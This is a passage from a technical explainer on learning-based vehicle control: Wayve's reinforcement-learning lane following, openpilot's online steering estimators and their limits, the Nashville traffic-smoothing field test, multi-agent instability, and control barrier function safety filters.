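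Real networks often recover from such growth. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained many variants of a related algorithm, Q-learning, on 57 Atari video games. No true value in these games could exceed 100, so any larger estimate was unrealistic. Standard Q-learning produced such estimates in 61% of runs. They often passed a million before falling back to plausible levels, but none grew without bound. Agents with unrealistic estimates also tended to play worse. Prioritised replay, which Wayve used, raised the share of affected runs from 2% to 23% in a more stable variant of the algorithm.

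When the critic's estimates are temporarily wrong, the actor keeps following their gradient. In a video game, the resulting bad policy only loses points, but in a car that is learning on the road, it controls a moving vehicle.

Even without runaway growth, DDPG tends to overestimate the value of the actor's choices. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved this under certain assumptions and measured it on two simulated walking robots. Suppose steering slightly left or right is worth 10 either way, but the critic estimates 11 for left and 9 for right. The actor shifts to the left, and the inflated 11 enters the targets for earlier states. The critic's errors may average zero over all actions, but the actor's updates favour actions with positive errors.

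On a road, the car then carries out the overrated action. If the result is bad, the experience enters the buffer and later training lowers the estimate, so the algorithm can correct the mistake only after the car has made it. That is harmless in a simulator, but in the Twizy a person had to take the wheel.

### Remedies borrowed and rediscovered

DDPG already includes some protection. It calculates targets using separate copies of the actor and the critic, known as *target networks*, whose parameters θ′ follow the trained ones slowly:

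θ′_new = τθ + (1 − τ)θ′

Because τ is much smaller than 1, the target can't jump each time the critic changes. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning went very badly in many tasks without these copies. But the copies don't remove the underlying problem. In the two-state example, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, a periodically updated copy only slows the divergence.

Fujimoto and colleagues reduce overestimation by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates in the target. Some estimates then become too low, but this does less damage because the actor moves away from actions with low ratings, so the errors don't spread in the same way.

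Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved that several algorithms that would otherwise diverge can be made to converge by adding two projections to the target network's update and a penalty on large parameters. These additions closely resemble projection and leakage in adaptive controllers, and the penalty, like leakage, leaves a small error. The proof covers linear approximators, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, so it does not guarantee convergence for a network like the one in the Twizy.

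Another option is to learn only from the current policy's own driving. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is more stable because the value estimates and the policy improve together and stay consistent. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also suggests this approach, but adds that two of the three conditions can be enough to cause instability. A car would need more new attempts, including more that end in a takeover, because the computer could no longer reuse old ones.

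### What a 250-metre road can show

The experiment showed that a standard RL algorithm can learn lane following on a real car from very little driving. The VAE version trained over a distance shorter than the road, so the policy probably handled some stretches it had not practised. This is an achievement for a network that started with random parameters and learned without labelled images or a map.

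It is much weaker evidence of how reliably the car drove. Zero takeovers in 250 metres is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If takeovers happened at random, once every 83 metres on average, the car would have a 5% chance of finishing the road without one. The table also reports the best performance for each version, not the average over repeated training runs. This matters for DDPG because, when Lillicrap and colleagues trained it several times on the driving game Torcs, some runs produced a policy that could complete a lap, while others never learned to drive sensibly.

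The low speed made exploration tolerable. At 10 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in the second that a safety driver might need to react to a sudden swerve. At 50 km/h it travels almost 14 metres in that time, and the swerve could put it in the opposite lane or on the pavement. The road was private, and the undo function removed any episodes that other drivers interrupted from the training data, so the policy learned nothing about how to share a road.

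Most of the experiment's safety came from the person in the driver's seat, who had to recognise each failure, stop it and put the car back. So Wayve's result doesn't show that a car could explore safely without a human. Later researchers have tried using a safety filter to prevent failures instead.

### What the takeover reward misses

A reward based on takeovers is easy to set up because it relies on the safety driver's judgement and requires no map or formula for good driving. But the only feedback the algorithm gets from the driver is whether they intervened. A car that steers jerkily or passes 10 centimetres from a wall earns the same reward as one that drives smoothly in the middle of the lane at the same speed, as long as the driver does not intervene.

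The reward also depends on who is supervising. The same policy can earn different scores on the same road because a cautious driver intervenes early, while a relaxed one lets the car recover. In the simulator, Kendall and colleagues found that ending episodes conservatively led to a better policy. A driver who gradually comes to trust the car would instead intervene later, and the algorithm would count the delay as better driving.

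The reward also doesn't distinguish between serious and trivial failures. At a steady reward of r per step and a discount factor of 0.9, uninterrupted driving has a value of r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r. If a takeover ends the episode after the current step, the value is r. The takeover therefore lowers the value by 9r, the reward for nine steps of travel, whether the car was about to touch a grass verge or hit a pedestrian. An engineer could add a larger penalty for dangerous situations, but would then need a way to detect them.

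Kendall and colleagues also point out that a policy might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, to make a takeover less likely, because the reward doesn't require the car to reach a destination. They add that the training signal weakens as the car improves. A policy that fails every 20 metres produces 50 takeovers in a kilometre, while one that fails every 10,000 kilometres produces almost none in a year of ordinary driving.

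This is a problem for the plan Wayve described at the time. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?* quotes the company imagining a fleet that starts at 95% of the quality of a human driver. By learning from takeovers, it might reach 96% after a day, 98% after a week and 99% after a month, and perhaps exceed human drivers after a few months. These numbers were illustrative. To reach them, the fleet would have to improve rapidly just as takeovers became rarer and the remaining failures were those a short experiment is least likely to include.

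### How Wayve trains its cars now

A year after the lane-following experiment, Wayve demonstrated urban driving with imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning, according to the thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023). The policy received a route map, which supplied the destination that the 2018 reward lacked. The human examples also showed what the driver did at every recorded moment, whereas a takeover shows only that something went wrong.

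Wayve still uses a single large neural network for driving, but according to its recent descriptions, it trains the network in data centres. Microsoft, whose cloud service Wayve uses, describes thousands of connected graphics processors that train and validate Wayve's models. When Wayve expanded to the United States, it collected 500 hours of American training data, and its model then approached its British level of performance, according to company figures that James (2025) reported in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*. Wayve thus adapted its model to a new country by adding data to the training set, not by letting each car learn its new surroundings.

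On 3 September 2026, Wayve and Uber began offering supervised rides to the public in London. Wayve (2026) announced the rides on a website that summarises the company's "fleet learning loop" as training, evaluating and deploying foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. The trade site EVMagz reports that Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick to find out whether its simulated driving videos are good enough for formal safety evaluation.

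Some of Wayve's language still recalls its 2018 experiment. The Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026) repeats the company's claim that its AI Driver learns from experience in a similar way to humans. A passenger might take this to mean that the taxi is learning during the ride. A Wayve release published by one of its investors, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, describes the system as running entirely on the vehicle's own computer, but a network can run on board without its parameters changing. Wayve does not state in these accounts whether the parameters stay fixed between releases, but it describes evaluating the system between training and deployment, which would make little sense if they didn't.

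## Driver assistance that adjusts itself to each car

Like Wayve, the American company comma.ai trains its driving network centrally. But its driver-assistance software, openpilot, also learns online in customers' cars. While a car is moving, small programs on board estimate a few numbers that describe the car, such as how sharply it turns for a given steering effort. The steering controller uses the new values on the same trip.

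Owners run openpilot on a camera-equipped device that sends steering, accelerator and brake commands to the car. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must always supervise it. The code is open source, so anyone can check which values the learning programs may change and by how much. The limits given here come from undated copies of the code on comma's documentation site, and newer releases may use different ones.

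### What the software estimates

The driving network outputs the path the car should follow. Other software converts that path into steering commands, and the right conversion differs between cars, even two cars of the same model.

A program called paramsd estimates the *steering ratio*, which is the angle of the steering wheel divided by the angle of the road wheels, and the *angle offset*, which is the steering-wheel angle that the sensor reports when the car is going straight. At low speed, a car's rate of turn is roughly

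ω = v·tan(δ)/L, with δ = (reported angle − offset)/ratio

where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the angle of the road wheels. The program compares the rate of turn that its vehicle model predicts with the rate that the sensors measure, and adjusts its estimates to reduce the difference. It uses a *Kalman filter*, which weighs each new measurement against the current estimate according to how uncertain each one is.

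Small errors in these numbers matter. Suppose the steering-angle sensor is 3 degrees off in a car with a steering ratio of 14 and 2.7 metres between its axles. If the software holds the steering wheel where the sensor reads straight ahead, the road wheels are 0.21 degrees off centre. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h), ignoring tyre slip, the car moves sideways by about 1.1 metres in two seconds. Engineers at comma have reported many cars with poor wheel alignment or badly mounted steering-angle sensors. Autoware Foundation's *Steer Offset Estimator*, part of another open-source driving system, corrects the same kind of error and attributes it to mechanical tolerances and sensor calibration.

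At higher speeds the tyres slip sideways as they turn the car, so paramsd also estimates a *stiffness factor* for them. According to the *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model*, openpilot multiplies the standard stiffness of both the front and the rear tyres by this one number. If only the front tyres are worn, no single value is correct for both pairs, so the filter's estimate is a compromise.

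Many cars accept steering commands as torque, or turning force. For these cars, a second program, torqued, estimates the friction in the steering and the lateral (sideways) acceleration that a given command produces. At first, comma set these values for each model from fleet data. But according to *openpilot 0.9.0*, the company's post on the release that introduced torqued, the averages did not suit every car of a model because tyre wear, tyre pressure, road quality and the steering column also affected the response.

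### One estimator, step by step

The program torqued assumes a straight-line relationship:

a = F·u + b

Here u is the steering command, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a is the lateral acceleration, corrected for the road's banking. The factor F is the acceleration that a full command would produce if the linear relationship held that far, and b is a constant offset.

The program matches each acceleration measurement with the command that caused it, allowing for the delay in the steering. It keeps the pair only if openpilot has been steering for the previous two seconds without the driver touching the steering. The car must also be travelling faster than 15 metres a second (54 km/h), the command must be more than 2% of the maximum, and the lateral acceleration must not exceed 1 m/s². These rules exclude parking manoeuvres, sharp bends and moments when the driver is helping to steer.

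Next, torqued sorts the pairs into eight ranges of steering command between −0.5 and 0.5. It uses a fit only once it has at least 4,000 pairs in total, including at least 500 in each of the four ranges nearest the centre, 300 in each of the next two and 100 in each of the outermost two. At 20 measurements a second, this takes at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds of suitable driving, and usually longer because the outer ranges fill only in bends. A straight motorway provides thousands of points close to zero, which are of little use for estimating the slope of the line. Requiring pairs in every range serves the same purpose as persistent excitation in adaptive control, but openpilot waits for bends to provide the variation instead of adding steering movements to create it.

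For each fit, the program takes 2,000 of the stored pairs and looks for three numbers p, q and r, with p² + q² + r² = 1, that minimise the sum of

(p·u + q + r·a)²

The estimates are then F = −p/r and b = −q/r. This method, *total least squares*, allows for noise in both the command and the acceleration. Ordinary least squares treats the command as exact, so noise in the command would make the estimated slope too shallow. Friction spreads the points into a band around the line, because the steering needs extra torque to start moving in either direction. The program estimates friction as 1.5 times the standard deviation of the points' distance from the line.

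Four times a second, torqued moves the value in use a tiny part of the way towards the latest fit. With the published settings, a value that starts at the car model's average covers half the difference in about four minutes and 80% in about 17 minutes, and later changes are slower. Torqued saves the values and the stored pairs for the next trip, and reloads them only if the car model and its standard settings still match. In the published copy, only Toyota and Hyundai group cars with torque steering use the learned values.

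Each range holds up to 1,500 pairs, and a new pair replaces an old one only when the range is full. After a change of tyres, the central ranges could refill within minutes of suitable driving, while the outer ranges might still hold pairs from the old tyres weeks later. The fit would then combine data from both sets of tyres.

### The limits and what happens at them

Both programs restrict their estimates, but they respond differently when an estimate goes too far. The limits for paramsd come from the *Source code for selfdrive.locationd.paramsd*:

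| Estimate | Permitted range | Response outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration factor F | 0.7 to 1.3 times the model's standard value | torqued uses the nearest limit |
| Steering friction | 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard value | torqued uses the nearest limit |
| Acceleration offset b | no explicit limit | none |
| Steering ratio | 0.5 to 2 times the standard value | paramsd marks its output invalid |
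| Tyre stiffness factor | 0.2 to 5 | paramsd marks its output invalid |
| Road bank angle | −10 to 10 degrees | paramsd marks its output invalid |

The angle offset also has a validity limit. Once the offset or the bank angle exceeds its limit, it must fall below a lower threshold (8 degrees for the bank angle) before paramsd accepts it again. This keeps the output from switching repeatedly between valid and invalid.

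If a calculation in paramsd produces a result that is not a number, the program restarts from the standard values. If this happens in torqued, that program discards its stored pairs and collects new ones. When paramsd loads saved values, it also discards any that belong to another car model or contain an impossible steering ratio.

The program resets the stiffness factor to 1 at the start of every trip. According to a comment in the code, stiffness can fall on a wet road and would then be too low for the next drive, and the program has no way to detect this. The reset also discards what the car has correctly learned about worn tyres, so the car has to learn it again on every trip.

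### A soft tyre and a faulty sensor

Suppose a model's standard value of F is 2.0 m/s², so torqued limits it to between 1.4 and 2.6 m/s², and the path requires a lateral acceleration of 0.7 m/s². Leaving aside friction and later corrections, the controller sends a command of 0.7/F.

| Situation | True F | F from the fit | F in use | Actual acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn, soft tyres, no learning | 1.2 | none | 2.0 | 0.42 |
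| Worn, soft tyres, learning | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| Sensor reads 25% high, learning | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| Sensor reads 40% high, learning | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Sensor reads 40% high, no learning | 2.0 | none | 2.0 | 0.70 |

With worn tyres, learning reduces the shortfall from 40% to 14%, and the limit prevents it from removing the rest. With the faulty sensor, the frozen value would have been right, and learning causes the error. The limit then helps only a little, raising the acceleration from 0.50 to 0.54. If a sensor reads 25% high, the error stays within the limit, so torqued adjusts for all of it as if the car had changed.

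For a car with the standard response, the limits allow a command to be up to 23% too weak or 43% too strong. If the sensor reads 40% low, the fit gives 1.2, torqued uses the lower limit of 1.4, and the car accelerates sideways at 1.0 m/s² instead of 0.7. Without correction, it would move 0.6 metres too far towards the inside of the bend in two seconds. The error would normally be smaller, because the controller has a feedback correction and the cameras show where the car is in its lane, but any feedback that relied on the faulty sensor would also be wrong.

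The feedback also becomes stronger when F is too low, because the controller uses the same factor to convert a correction into torque. In the cruise-control example, making each correction 43% stronger would raise ηh from 1.2 to 1.7, and the loop would remain stable. If ηh were 1.5 to begin with, it would rise to 2.1 and the loop would become unstable. Because F is limited to a range, engineers can test the steering at both ends of it before release.

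A constant sensor error changes b but not the slope. If the estimate of road bank is wrong by 1 degree, for example, every acceleration measurement shifts by about 0.17 m/s². The rule that rejects accelerations above 1 m/s² restricts b only indirectly, and torqued has no explicit limit on it.

Petrol engines have used a similar correction, *fuel trim*, for decades. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust shows whether the engine is burning too much or too little fuel for the air it takes in. The engine computer raises or lowers the fuel supply by a percentage and saves any lasting correction. If an air leak pushes the long-term correction beyond a limit, often about 25%, the computer stores a fault code and turns on a warning light.

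That warning matters because a driver may not notice a fault, such as a slowly leaking tyre, if the steering software keeps adjusting for it. When paramsd marks its output invalid, the driver is alerted, much as with fuel trim. By contrast, torqued logs the unrestricted estimate, where an engineer could find it, but still marks the restricted value as valid. The program does not alert the driver when the estimate reaches its limit.

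### Faults that drivers could notice

Before torqued existed, comma published a reliability report on openpilot 0.8.14 that covered 11,557 hours of assisted driving. It lists eight cases, on seven devices, in which an invalid vehicle model made openpilot disengage, or about one per 1,445 hours, compared with one per 56 hours for a temporary loss of steering control. The report doesn't give the cause of each case, so some may have been correct responses to a badly aligned car.

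An earlier version of the offset learner used gradient descent and made cars run towards the inside or the outside of bends. The Kalman filter removed this bias in comma's comparison. But on long straight roads, where the data contain little information about steering ratio or tyre stiffness, the filter's uncertainty kept growing, and its estimates could then change rapidly. The engineers addressed this by feeding the filter its own current estimates as if they were weak measurements, which keeps the uncertainty from growing but adds no information about the car.

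Another problem began in a program that the learners depend on to estimate the car's motion. Erratic GPS readings occasionally made its estimates less accurate, so a later release removed GPS from the calculation to keep them from affecting the steering. A limit on the steering ratio would not have been enough, because a bad measurement can produce a ratio that is wrong but still plausible.

Comma doesn't mention any crashes in its accounts of these problems. But these are the company's own accounts, and a driver who corrects a slightly wide turn may never report it.

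### Learning about the car and learning to drive

Regulators worry about cars that change individually after approval, and openpilot's estimators do change individual cars. However, they change only how the software follows a path, whereas changing the driving network's weights could alter which path it chooses. If F is wrong, the car turns too much or too little. Wrong weights could make it stop for a shadow or ignore a red light, and these errors might appear only in situations that nobody tested.

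A mechanic can check a steering ratio or a tyre pressure against an independent measurement, but can't do this for one weight among millions. Limiting how far each weight can change would not help much either, because many small, permitted changes can add up to very different driving. Physical parameters also have a sensible value to fall back on. If F is unreliable, the average for that car model will usually steer the car acceptably, while a single weight restored to its old value may not fit the others.

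However, the learned values keep their physical meaning only as far as the model behind them is accurate. Rain changes the stiffness factor, as tyre wear does, and a sensor fault changes F. Engineers still have to test the learning program. *Process replay*, a page of openpilot's documentation, describes a test that runs recorded drives through individual programs, including paramsd, and compares the output with a known good result. This catches accidental changes in how the program learns, but it cannot check the values that each customer's car will learn later.

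A newer estimator, lagd, learns the delay between a steering command and the car's response, which varies between cars of the same model. Before enabling it, comma added a trial on the road. *openpilot 0.9.9* describes running lagd in shadow mode, in which it calculates the delay but the car doesn't use the result. After the trial, comma reported in *openpilot 0.10* that the values reliably converged for different cars, and its notes for the *0.10.0 Release* list the learned delay as enabled. Estimates can also settle on a wrong value if a sensor has a steady bias.

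The driving network is still trained centrally. The post *openpilot 0.11* says that comma trained that release's driving model entirely in a learned simulation, in which neural networks generate the driving video. But both the network and torqued rely on an accurate steering delay, so an error in lagd can affect the planned path and make torqued match commands with the wrong accelerations. Even with every weight frozen, two cars with the same release can drive differently because they have learned different delays.

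## A frozen reinforcement-learning controller in one hundred cars

In November 2022, about 100 cars joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Most of them chose their speed with a neural network that researchers had trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The network did all its learning before the test. But it was meant to change how the traffic behind each car moved, so using it could change the conditions it had been trained for.

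The CIRCLES Consortium, which ran the test, hoped smoother traffic could save at least 10% of the energy used. Its main partners were UC Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers-Camden universities, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

### How a small disturbance becomes a jam

When a driver brakes briefly, the driver behind reacts a moment later. By then the gap has shrunk, so the second driver has to slow down more than the first to restore it, and the third has to slow down more than the second. Engineers call a line of cars *string unstable* if a disturbance grows this way as it passes from car to car.

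Suppose each driver loses 1.1 times as much speed as the driver ahead. If the first car slows by 1 metre a second, the tenth car behind it slows by 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 metres a second, the twentieth by 6.7 and the twenty-fifth by 10.8. In traffic moving at 10 metres a second, that small initial slowdown forces the twenty-fifth car behind to stop.

A car can reduce the disturbance by keeping a longer gap and letting it shrink while the car ahead is slow. If every 25th car does this, the 24 human drivers in between, each amplifying the disturbance by 10%, multiply it by 1.1²⁴, or about 9.8. The controlled car must then cut it to about a tenth to stop the growth. If every tenth car does it, each needs to cut the disturbance only to 42%. Real amplification varies with speed and with how quickly the disturbance comes and goes, but with fewer controlled cars, each must still reduce the disturbance more.

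*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 21 people drove round a circular track until waves formed. When one car switched to a hand-written controller, the variance in speed fell by 50% to 80% and fuel use by 20% to 40%. However, a wave on a ring keeps returning to the same controlled car, whereas on a motorway it passes each car only once.

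### Training in a one-lane simulator

The researchers drove an instrumented car along a 14.5 km section of I-24 and recorded its speed and its gap to the car ahead. The westbound recordings, which they used for most of the training, cover 8.8 hours. In the simulator, the first car replayed a recording, the RL car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the RL car. Each simulated human accelerated according to the Intelligent Driver Model:

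acceleration = 1.3 × [1 − (v/35)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = 2 + 1.24v + vΔv/3.22

Here v is the driver's speed, s the gap, s* the gap the driver wants and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. At a steady 15 metres a second, the driver keeps a gap of about 21 metres. If the car ahead suddenly drives 2 metres a second slower, s* rises from 20.6 to 29.9 metres and the driver brakes at about 1.4 m/s². In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) say they chose the model's settings so that waves would grow at speeds below 18 metres a second.

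The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It lets the current policy drive, makes the actions that led to higher total reward more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Unlike the algorithm in Wayve's Twizy, it doesn't keep reusing old driving data.

The reward took several attempts. At first it penalised only the RL car's own fuel use and acceleration. Every moment of driving therefore cost points, and the simulated cars crashed to avoid further penalties. A second version still produced crashes and large gaps. The crashes stopped when the team counted the fuel used by the 24 cars behind as well and made the policy look further ahead, but the car then kept the largest gap the rules allowed. The final reward at each step was

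r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃E − c₄P

where a is the acceleration, E the average fuel consumption of the RL car and its followers, and P equals 1 if the gap is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each penalty. The target speed came from the Speed Planner, a program on a central server. It combined reports from the controlled cars with commercial data on average traffic speeds, which were about three minutes old.

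The deployed controller received the car's speed, the target speed, recent driving history, the current cruise-control settings and a signal showing whether a car was within about 80 metres. It did not receive the distance to that car, because the team could not read it in most of the fleet. It output a maximum speed and one of three following gaps (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds) for the factory cruise control, which still did the braking and accelerating.

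Software also limited the speed setting to no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. It then limited the result to between 20 and 73 mph. At an average of 50 mph, the setting could therefore range from 35 to 55 mph.

The controller consisted of two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for higher speeds. In simulated free-flowing traffic, the low-speed network on its own had cut the average speed by more than a quarter. With 4% of cars controlled, the combined controller gave these simulated results, where a range covers two versions of the Speed Planner:

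| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon, all human | Miles per gallon, 4% controlled | Change in traffic flow | Change in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | 37.9 | 46.0 to 49.2 | +1.7% to +2.7% | −2.1% to −2.3% |
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Free flow | 36.9 | 36.8 | +1.5% to +1.6% | +0.3% to +0.4% |

The benefit depends heavily on the traffic. In another simulated jam, Jang and colleagues found an improvement of 9.1% in miles per gallon.

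### What stayed fixed during the test

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 97 Nissan Rogues and a few Cadillacs and Toyotas. Before the test, the consortium imposed a "controller freeze", after which it allowed no substantial changes. It had 12 vehicle controllers and two versions of the Speed Planner to choose from, and picked the two-network RL controller for the cars that accepted cruise-control settings. The Toyotas, which accepted direct acceleration commands, ran a different controller.

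Engineers exported the trained network to a file in a standard format called ONNX, which a small computer in each car ran. Software of this kind normally calculates outputs without adjusting the parameters, and the deployment steps that Jang and colleagues list include no training in the car. The network was therefore almost certainly frozen while the cars drove. The software around it was not:

| Day | Main fleet | Problems and changes |
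|---|---|---|
| Monday | More than 80 Nissans on factory cruise control | Five RL cars revealed faults, including a setting of 59 mph at a standstill |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | Eight RL cars tried new speed limits and a new check of direction |
| Wednesday | More than 80 Nissans with RL | The planner's server was offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80 Nissans with RL | The server answered slowly or not at all |
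| Friday | 100 Nissans with RL, by Jang and colleagues' count | Stored answers made the server over 100 times faster |

The RL controller was meant to work only on the westbound side, and one of the faults was in the check for direction of travel. At first, the software checked whether the car's latitude was rising. In stationary traffic, small GPS errors could make it seem to fall, so the software registered the car as no longer going west. Repairing a fault like this can change how a car drives from one day to the next, even though its network is frozen.

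### What the cameras recorded

A set of 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle on about four miles of the motorway. Using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, Jang and colleagues grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest car with its controller switched on. They chose this method because they could not know how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, and they considered the days too different to compare directly.

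Close behind a controlled car, speeds varied less and vehicles burned fuel at a lower rate. Speed variation, fuel rate and average speed all rose steadily with distance. For one hour on Friday, the team also measured how widely speeds and accelerations were spread among vehicles slower than 23 metres a second. They used the determinant of a variance matrix, which was 10.23 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres. Its square root is proportional to the area the data cover on a plot of speed against acceleration, so that area was about 16% smaller near the controlled cars.

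These patterns fit a smoothing effect, but some could appear even if the controllers did nothing. Suppose a controlled car passes a bridge every minute. At 10 metres a second the controlled cars are 600 metres apart, and at 30 they are 1,800 metres apart. Vehicles far behind a controlled car are therefore more likely to be in fast traffic.

Fast cars also burn more fuel per second, even when they use less per metre. For example, a car that burns 1.0 gram a second at 10 metres a second uses 0.10 grams per metre, while one that burns 1.5 grams a second at 20 metres a second uses 0.075 grams per metre. The fuel comparison by distance therefore doesn't show how much fuel a journey saved. Friday's comparison of slower vehicles avoids much of this problem, but it covers a single hour and gives no margin of error for either value.

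Comparisons between days provide even weaker evidence. Jang and colleagues compare Friday with Tuesday, when the main fleet was not driving, and find that the clusters of slow and fast driving were less distinct on Friday. They warn that Tuesday's bad weather may have affected the data. Their paper is also inconsistent about Friday's speeds, which have the smallest variance according to the text but a higher standard deviation according to the caption of Friday's chart.

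Lee and colleagues mapped fuel use per metre, which avoids the problem with fuel per second. On Wednesday, two cars with active controllers visibly weakened a wave. It grew again as it passed four cars with inactive controllers, and then several more active cars weakened it again. Lee and colleagues call this an anecdote. They also point to a patch of high fuel use at 8:25 that morning, when all the controllers nearby were off. Part of the patch was on an uphill stretch, where fuel use was higher anyway, but Thursday's map shows no patch of similar size. They conclude only that the controlled cars may have improved efficiency. Jang and colleagues call their own findings preliminary and say that further analysis could change them.

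*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports fuel savings of up to 20% in simulation, not on the motorway. The savings are for all road users in the most congested scenarios, with fewer than 5% of vehicles controlled.

### How a frozen policy changes its own conditions

The training recordings came from traffic without these controllers. Once the controllers are on the road, other drivers respond to them, so a policy can perform differently from one month to the next even if its parameters stay fixed. The policy's effect on the data also complicates training.

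A controlled car needs a gap in front of it to absorb a traffic wave, but another driver can move into that gap. Lichtlé and colleagues trained their controller without lane changes and added them only for evaluation. With 4% of cars controlled, fuel economy on one simulated trip improved by 17.1% without lane changes but only 8.4% with them. On two of the six trips, the improvement was larger with lane changes. The simulated drivers changed lanes at rates measured on I-24 and didn't learn from experience. Real commuters might notice after a few weeks that certain cars always leave room, and cut in more often.

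Controlled cars also change conditions for one another. Jang and colleagues trained the policy with one RL car behind a recorded human driver, then simulated ten RL cars in a line of 200 vehicles. The waves had already weakened by the time they reached the later RL cars, which kept smaller gaps on average. The changed conditions were helpful in this simulation. On the road, the controlled cars also affected one another through the Speed Planner, which used their reports to calculate their target speeds. If those cars slowed down, the planner could treat the slowdown as congestion and lower the targets further.

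The drivers' behavior also changed. Controllers were on 38% of the time on Wednesday and 78% on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise partly to drivers becoming more comfortable with the automation and partly to more reliable traffic information, but the second explanation is hard to reconcile with the server trouble that Jang and colleagues list for Thursday. The network's influence on the traffic roughly doubled overnight, although its parameters did not change.

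Engineers can prepare a policy for some variation before freezing it by adding disturbances during training. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reviews an experiment with scaled-down vehicles at a roundabout, where a policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without noise. But random noise does not represent drivers who have learned to exploit a gap. Central retraining on newer traffic could account for these drivers, but releasing the retrained policy would change the traffic again.

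### When many cars learn at once

A frozen fleet at least gives other road users stable behaviour to adapt to. If every car updates its own policy, each one learns in traffic that the others keep changing, which researchers call *non-stationarity*. This also makes old data misleading, since a record of how a neighbouring car reacted last week is out of date once that car's policy has changed.

The step-size rule from the cruise-control example can become unstable when several cars learn at once. Suppose several controlled cars share a stretch of road, and after each trip every learning car corrects its own extra gap by η times the error in their combined gap. If only one car learns, each trip multiplies the error by 1 − η. With η = 1.2 the factor is −0.2, and the error soon disappears. If two cars learn, both make the full correction and the factor becomes 1 − 2η = −1.4, so the error grows.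 For N learning cars, the rule is stable only if η is below 2/N.

An engineer testing one car at a time would never see this instability. A fleet of 100 would need η below 0.02 to remain stable, and at that rate a car learning alone would take more than 34 trips to halve an error.

Smaller steps don't help when the learners have opposing goals. Imagine two taxi companies whose cars can wait in either of two streets. Company A does better in the street that B prefers, because customers gather there, while B does better away from A. Let x and y be the strength of each company's preference for the first street, with zero meaning no preference. If each company follows its own gradient,

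x_new = x + ηy and y_new = y − ηx

then x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² in every round. With η = 0.1, the distance from balance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 rounds. Limits on x and y would stop the growth, but the companies could keep chasing each other between the two streets.

Joint learning can also work well. Jang and colleagues describe a simulation of the I-210, a California motorway, in which the automated cars learned by *multi-agent RL*, where several learners train in the same environment. With 10% of the cars automated, average fuel consumption fell by 25% without reducing traffic flow. The controller also worked at shares of automated cars and downstream speed limits that were not used in training.

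That evidence comes only from simulations in which the human drivers followed a formula. The tests also measured a controller that had already been trained, so they didn't show what happens when cars keep learning in traffic. The Nashville test can't provide the missing evidence, because the team trained its policy with one learner at a time and the cars then ran it frozen. Lichtlé and colleagues suggest multi-agent RL as future work, to make the controllers robust to interactions with one another.

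## Learning on the vehicle behind a safety filter

In Wayve's 2018 experiment, a safety driver intervened after the policy had begun to make each mistake. A safety filter is software that checks each action before the vehicle carries it out. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a ground vehicle that learned online behind such a filter, using a method called SOAR-Flow. Its policy started from 24 human demonstrations and kept learning on two obstacle courses. The researchers then froze the policy and tested it on a course the vehicle had never driven.

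### A control barrier function, with numbers

The filter relies on a *control barrier function*, h, a formula whose value is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. (It is unrelated to the h in the cruise-control example.) The vehicle may approach the boundary, but only at a limited rate:

h(next state) ≥ ρ × h(current state), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1

If h is 10 and ρ is 0.9, h must be at least 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. It can keep shrinking towards zero but cannot become negative.

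Take a car on a straight road that can brake at 5 m/s². From a speed of v it needs v²/10 metres to stop. With a stationary obstacle d metres ahead, a suitable barrier function is h = d − v²/10, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s when it detects an obstacle 15 metres ahead. It needs 10 metres to stop, so h = 5. With ρ = 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second, h must be at least 4.5 after the next step:

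| Acceleration (m/s²) | Next speed (m/s) | Next distance (m) | Next h (m) | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10.10 | 14.00 | 3.79 | no |
| 0 | 10.00 | 14.00 | 4.00 | no |
| −2 | 9.80 | 14.01 | 4.41 | no |
| −2.5 | 9.75 | 14.01 | 4.51 | yes |
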